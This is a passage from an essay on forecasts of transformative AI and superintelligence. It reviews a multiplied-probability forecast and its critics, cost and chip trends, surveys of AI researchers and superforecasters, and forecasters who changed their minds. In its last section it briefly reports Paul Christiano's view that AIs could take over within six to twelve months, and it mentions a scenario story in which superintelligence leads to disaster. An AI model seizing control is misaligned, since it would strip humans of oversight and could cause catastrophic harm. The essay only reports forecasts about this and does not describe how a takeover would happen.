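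Sanders defended the 60% in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the paper. He said that twenty years isn't long and that AI scientists have often been overconfident, but he called forecasts above 60% "completely reasonable". One commenter thought a lack of ideas was hardly an obstacle. The commenter was 80% confident that 2023 methods would produce an AGI if given about $10^{50}$ operations, a physically impossible amount of computing power, and 50% confident that 2013 methods would. Sanders put the chance of success at the first attempt at 0.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percent. The exchange shows how much informed people disagreed about whether a theory was missing.

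On the learning step, Sanders's main critic in the discussion argued that practice needn't take long, because people learn to use unfamiliar machinery within tens of hours and ten thousand copies of an AI could practise at once. Sanders agreed with much of this but expected real-world practice to be a bottleneck. A computer can simulate a board game perfectly and tell who has won, but it can't do the same for driving, so self-driving companies spend billions on fleets and human supervisors. He later added that companies very rarely hire a chief executive with under two years' experience, however clever the candidate, because some skills take years of dealing with people. Both points are fair, but they apply to different jobs, because pooling experience helps much more when feedback takes an hour than when it takes five years.

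### Whether the steps should be multiplied

The simplest objection is that the steps are correlated. If ten steps each have a 58% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.4% if they are independent, but 58% if they always succeed or fail together. Treating correlated steps as independent can therefore give an answer that is far too low.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. The correct rule for any chain of events is

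$$P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \text{ and} \dots) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2) \times \dots$$

where each factor is the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded, and they meant every figure in that sense. Sanders said that their forecast for chips would have been much lower than 46% if they hadn't already assumed an AGI worth making chips for.

This answers the objection in principle, but it's hard to do in practice. Another commenter noticed that the paper puts the risk of a depression at about 0.5% a year, close to the historical rate. By that step, the forecaster is supposed to be imagining a world with cheap AGI, good robots and booming factories, where a depression ought to be less likely. People who try to imagine such a world tend to slip back into assuming present conditions, which lowers the product of the probabilities each time.

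Sanders's main critic made a more basic objection, that many of the steps are quantities that can make up for each other, and conditional probabilities don't fix this. Suppose a drive has five stretches, and each is as likely to go faster than expected as slower. The chance that all five go faster is $1/2^5$, or about 3%, but the chance that the whole drive does is 50%. Similarly, very efficient algorithms would need fewer chips, and a very capable AI might manage with clumsy robots. Sanders replied that the paper allows for this in places, since its forecast for chips averages over a wide range of possible computing needs. He was right about the chips, but the robots get a separate factor, and multiplying necessary steps leaves no natural way to include good luck. In the calculation, a war over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, can only lower the total, although one commenter saw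 perhaps a 20% chance that it would speed AI up.

Other readers cited what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy: anyone can make almost any event look improbable, even one that later happens, by dividing it into enough stages. Someone else pointed out that businesses often multiply stages to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and that this works fairly well. It works because businesses have measured how many visitors get through each stage, whereas there is no sample of civilisations that tried to build AGI from which to measure similar rates.

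However, the same ten steps give 41% when applied to the year 2100, which is a good defence against the charge that the paper's method always gives tiny answers.

### What has happened to the cost

The cost step was the most pessimistic, and it is now the easiest to check. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that imitating one synapse (a connection between neurons) takes about a million arithmetic operations each time it fires, so a human-equivalent AI would need an enormous amount of computing. To run one for $25 an hour, hardware and software together would have to become about 100,000 times more cost-efficient.

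Sanders's critic doubted that estimate because it implied that matching human vision should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet programs already matched people on many visual tasks. Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would add ten to twenty percentage points to the 16% and bring the final answer to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

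Prices have since fallen much faster than chips alone could explain. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year. The rate makes a huge difference to how long a 100,000-fold improvement would take:

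| What improves | Rate per year | Years for a 100,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, at the rate in the 2023 paper | 1.27 times | 48 |
| Chips, performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49 times | 29 |
| Price of a given score, lowest estimate in *The Price of Progress* | 5 times | 7 |
| Price of a given score, Roodman and Bye | 13 times | 4.5 |

These are the prices of things AI can already do, and nobody knows what an AGI would cost when it first appeared, so these prices don't show that AGI will cost $25 an hour by 2031. Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One of their readers objected that a benchmark price leaves out retries, checking and the person who signs off the work. Another suspected that investors were subsidising the prices, since AI companies lose money.

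Even so, 16% now looks much too low. If the first AGI cost $25,000 an hour and that cost fell 13-fold a year, it would reach $25 in under three years. At the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, it would take about four and a half. The cost step would then fail mainly if the first AGI arrived in the last few years before 2043 or cost far more than $25,000 an hour.

### Chips, power and robots

Chip production is also growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Each dollar buys about 49% more performance every year, so spending on chips must be rising by roughly two-thirds a year. Companies can build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes, in around two years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of such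 a data centre at $38 billion.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI models' output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated what this hardware could do. The supply of fast memory chips limits production, so they started from projected memory shipments up to the end of 2027. Chips made with that memory could run enough of today's best agents to work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. But the estimate doesn't measure how well the agents would do the work. In November Epoch AI tried six models,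 including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Cheap agents with such uneven abilities don't meet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition of transformative AGI.

The boom can't go on at this rate until 2043 either. Spending that rises by two-thirds a year would multiply more than 5,000-fold in seventeen years, and AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Whether the boom lasts long enough to produce an AGI depends on how much computing an AGI needs. In the forum discussion, Sanders considered a case in which training an early AGI takes between $3 \times 10^{30}$ and $3 \times 10^{35}$ operations. The largest training runs have grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, to about $10^{27}$ operations. If they kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach the bottom of his range in about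 five years and the top in about twelve. Their cost has been rising 3.5-fold a year, which would multiply it by about 500 in five years and by more than three million in twelve. Reaching the bottom of the range is conceivable, but reaching the top would require much cheaper computing.

The pessimists' estimate for robots has held up better. Sanders observed in 2023 that plenty of people would steer robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly anyone employed them to do it. Humans would have supplied the intelligence, so the robots' bodies must have been inadequate or too expensive. The argument is clever, though slow connections and awkward controls may be part of the reason so few people were hired. Robots' control systems are also still limited, partly because the video they learn from is scarce. There is no obvious reason to raise the 60% estimate by much.

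If, for example, we raise the cost step to 80% and the chip step to 70% and leave the others unchanged, the product becomes about 3%. That is nearly eight times the original answer, but still low.

Sanders thought he and his critic disagreed most about how much AI would speed up its own development. He argued that if AI did half of OpenAI's work, its 400 or so employees would only do the work of 800, and that if labour were free, a shortage of chips would hold them back instead. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic partly supports him, since researchers working about ten times as fast seem to have only doubled the pace of progress. But doubling the pace affects several of the ten steps at once, and doubling it again would affect them further.

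### Why a low chance by 2043 doesn't mean centuries

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 41%, compared with 0.4% by 2043, because they expected most of the obstacles to shrink. For example, a factory that companies can't finish by 2043 may be running by 2050. If every twenty years instead brought the same 0.4% chance, the total by 2100 would be about 1.5%, and it would take some 3,500 years to reach even odds.

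They also said that a definition that was easier to meet would have produced a higher probability. Sanders gave two examples, an AGI as smart as humans and AI that more than doubles the world economy. He described himself and his co-author as "very bullish on AI progress" and said it was scary to create entities that might be more powerful than humanity.

A sceptic who wanted to use this calculation to argue that transformative AI is centuries away would need to find a step that could delay it that long. Engineers usually reduce problems with costs, robots and power stations within decades, and a war or a depression would probably delay AI by years. A permanent ban could delay it for centuries, and so could a failure to invent the necessary algorithms. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of avoiding derailment by regulation at 70%, and they thought that people would more likely than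 not have the algorithms by 2043.

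## What surveys of AI researchers show, and how their forecasts have fared

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were two people multiplying their own guesses. Sceptics who want more authority than that cite polls of AI researchers, and the poll that suits them best dates from 2016. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought people were exaggerating the threat from superintelligence. On his behalf, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with a long record of important work. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the answers of the 80 who replied:

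| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

### What "more than 25 years" can mean

A sceptic can add the last two rows and accurately report that 92.5% of these experts didn't expect superintelligence within 25 years, which from March 2016 means by March 2041. But a fellow who expected it in 2045 had to choose the same answer as one who expected it in 2600, so the 54 people in the third row may have meant decades or centuries.

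The fellows couldn't express uncertainty either. Someone who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would probably have chosen "more than 25 years", because that was still the most likely answer.

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll, although he was worried about superintelligence. They added that most people think climate change is worth preparing for even though its worst effects are far off.

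They also denied that Etzioni's results contradicted the polls in Bostrom's book. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A researcher with those views would naturally have given Etzioni the third answer. Bostrom thought the respondents should have put more weight on later dates.

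Dafoe and Russell joked that Etzioni could just as well have written that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. The fellows who answered "never" are better evidence for a sceptic, since they made up a quarter of a distinguished group. But Etzioni didn't ask for their reasons, so a fellow who thought machines can't think and one who expected a permanent ban would have given the same answer.

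Ten years have now passed, and nobody has built a superintelligence by Bostrom's standard. The fellows were right to leave the first row empty.

### The same survey, 2047 or 2116

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran a much bigger survey in autumn 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals. It was the third in a series that began with the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when this would be true of every *occupation*. Both groups were told to think about what would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it.

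Each person gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves:

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. The second date is 69 years after the first, but it should be no later, because a job is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

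Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differed, but they offer several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the question about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they would otherwise have overlooked. Hanson distrusts abstract questions about AI for the same reason. Respondents may instead have had physical work in mind or, despite the instructions, thought about when employers would adopt the machines.

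Even a small change in wording doubled the forecast. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines that can do every task, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so they gave the two equal weight.

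A sceptic can quote 2116 and an optimist 2047 from the same survey, and neither date deserves much confidence. Even the later date was only 93 years away when the survey was done. The longest wait in the table is 142 years, from 2022 to 2164. Hanson reached "two to four centuries" only by extrapolating from researchers' estimates of past progress.

The date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. A sceptic might suspect that researchers got carried away, and some of the survey results support this. For 32 narrower tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates moved an average of one year earlier, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia also expected machines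 to be able to do every task 11 years sooner than everyone else, even though researchers everywhere can read the same papers.

### Newer forecasts

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. Language models drafted most of this review for the think tank RAND, and people checked it. It compares surveys with prediction markets and with models based on trends in computing power, both of which put AGI in the 2030s. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

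Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because independent methods all show it. I would give this agreement less weight, because people who forecast on websites read the surveys, and forecasters and survey respondents all see the same new models come out. Sarma and colleagues also warn that very few AGI forecasts have reached their predicted dates, so nobody knows which method to trust.

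The best recent source is a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

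In spring 2026 the panel considered AGI directly. The definition required a system on sale to the public that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts then gave dates on the assumption that this happens. Multiplying those probabilities by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

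| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance by 2100, but their middle date was 2047 instead of 2050. The remaining 20% covers every later date as well as never, so the typical expert gives the sceptics' answer of "centuries" less than a 20% chance.

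Some of this panel's forecasts are about how the panel itself will vote, which makes them easy to misread. For the first report, the experts estimated what share of the panel would eventually say that a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 best described the world. The reported figure was 23%, which readers took as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert could have given that answer while thinking rapid progress had no chance, if they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the Institute reworded its report after readers complained.

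### The 76% who doubt that scaling is enough

Sceptics also like to cite a survey that AAAI published in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The survey accompanied a report by 24 experienced researchers, including both Etzioni and Russell. AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents, of whom two-thirds were mainly academics and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body. So the 76% is probably a share of only those who answered the questions about AGI.

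Academics may also be more sceptical than the average AI researcher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the future of AI at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. This also makes the optimism inside those companies weaker evidence that the techniques will succeed.

But suppose the 76% are right. Their answer concerns one route to AGI, and the date depends on all of them. Let $s$ be the chance that scaling current methods produces AGI within thirty years, and $q$ the chance that something else does so in that time if scaling fails. The total is

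$$s + (1 - s)\,q.$$

Two researchers who both think scaling very unlikely to work, and set $s$ at 10%, would have given AAAI the same answer even if their totals were far apart. If one thinks a new idea is as likely as not and sets $q$ at 50%, that researcher's total is 55%. If the other sets $q$ at 5%, the total is 14.5%.

Many researchers seem to combine doubts about scaling with fairly early dates. The 2023 survey, which drew names from six sources including AAAI's own conference, gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task by 2047. Sutskever expects current methods to stop producing progress, yet his forecast was 5 to 20 years. AAAI's panel wrote that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building robots and similar agents with human-level abilities or beyond. The 76% is decent support for the claim that nobody had a viable procedure in early 2025, but it doesn't support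 the conclusion that such machines are far off.

It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Nearly 62% of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning thought that symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of the methods needed for human-level reasoning. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a language model working with Lean, which checks proofs by explicit rules. One could call that system a scaled-up version of 2024's methods or a new combination of methods.

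### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted, among other things, when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

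Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three other tests:

| Result | Chance from superforecasters | Chance from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups clearly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Multiplying the probabilities they gave for the four results puts the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. The true odds were much less extreme, because the four results weren't independent. The same improvements in language models lay behind all of them.

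The same people were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to get cheaper than it did, and expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much in 2024 as they did. So a general habit of caution doesn't seem to explain their mistake about AI.

Researchers' forecasts about mathematics have fared even worse. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top journals, and 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems (famous questions with a million-dollar reward each). OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture less than three years later, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, followed that November. Alpöge guided the AI's search for the proof, so a sceptic could say that AI hasn't yet solved one of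 these problems alone. But Murphy and colleagues' panel had also considered AI that only "substantially" helped with one. The median expert gave this just a 60% chance by 2040, and it happened the year after the forecast.

Some recent forecasts were nearly reached before the survey that collected them had closed. In the survey of April and May 2026, the panel predicted what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year, measured at 80% success instead of 50%. The best figure when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR tested a preview of Claude Mythos and got 3.1 hours.

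The median expert expected eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected them in 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If this measure doubled every 3.6 months, like METR's main one, it would have reached eight hours around October 2026. Such forecasts may get harder to check, though. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

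In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, which hardly anyone thought possible a year earlier. He adds that nobody yet knows how well they will do on less traditional questions. When superintelligence will arrive is surely one of these less traditional questions.

### Forecasts that were too early

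Optimists have a longer record of failed forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985, when those twenty years were up, the team behind CYC had only recently begun typing in facts by hand.

Geoffrey Hinton, who wrote the AlexNet paper with Sutskever and another student, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton later said he had meant only reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

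Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared forecasts from the 2016 survey of AI researchers with what had happened since. The researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, mostly by a small margin.

Simon and Hinton predicted that machines would replace people at whole jobs, while the forecasts that proved too cautious were mostly about passing a test or proving a theorem. These cases are few and hand-picked, but they fit the evidence from METR and OpenAI that AI does better on well-defined tasks than on real work. The pattern suggests that AI passes a given test sooner than people expect, but then takes longer than they expect to do the job that the test was meant to represent. Superintelligence requires both, so a forecast of it could be too early or too late.

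The tournament also shows how hard it is to tell which forecasters deserve trust. People who did well on its short-term questions were no more likely than others to hold any particular view about long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving things or unlikely events. Neither helps much with superintelligence, because predicting no change means predicting that it never comes, and nobody has a direct measure of progress towards it to extend.

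### People who changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter no longer expects superintelligence to take centuries. In a 2023 interview he said that recent AI had overturned some of his deepest beliefs and that he feared AI would soon leave humanity behind. He still didn't admire language models, and that same summer he published a scathing response to an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice.

Hofstadter abandoned his forecast of "a couple of centuries" in 2023, which weakens any argument that cites it on his authority. His reversal doesn't prove that his new view is right, since he had been overconfident before and may have changed his mind too hastily.

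Many others revised their forecast dates in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. The headline of Croxton's report that month quotes an expert admitting, "I was seriously wrong". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. He is best known for *AI 2027*, a story in which superintelligence leads to disaster. In January, TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that he now expected it to take longer, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* gave his new date for superintelligence as around 2034. By April, his median forecast for when an AI company would rather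 lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

In November the same group revised its forecast again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They now think AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's assessment, from which they calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. That is a good reason to revise the forecast, but also to be wary of the model's next one.

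Many of these changes of mind rest on the same assessment, so they shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence, and METR itself stressed how uncertain the assessment was. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He also complains that AI companies had been describing a similar speed-up for months, so people who were paying attention should have changed their forecasts sooner.

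Scott Aaronson was uncertain, rather than confident, that AI was far away. In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, he said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it was thousands of years off. He said his uncertainty was "in the exponent". In *On being wrong about AI*, he now says he was wrong not to think more seriously about the possibility that AI would transform civilisation within a decade.

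A little arithmetic shows what being uncertain in the exponent involves. Suppose somebody thinks the wait could be anything from one year to ten thousand, and considers each tenfold range equally likely:

| Wait | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 years | 25% |
| 10 to 100 years | 25% |
| 100 to 1,000 years | 25% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 years | 25% |

This person can truthfully say that superintelligence may be thousands of years away, but should also give it a 50% chance of arriving within a century. If the range extends to a million years, that chance is still one in three. A sceptic who puts it close to zero needs a positive reason to rule out an early arrival.
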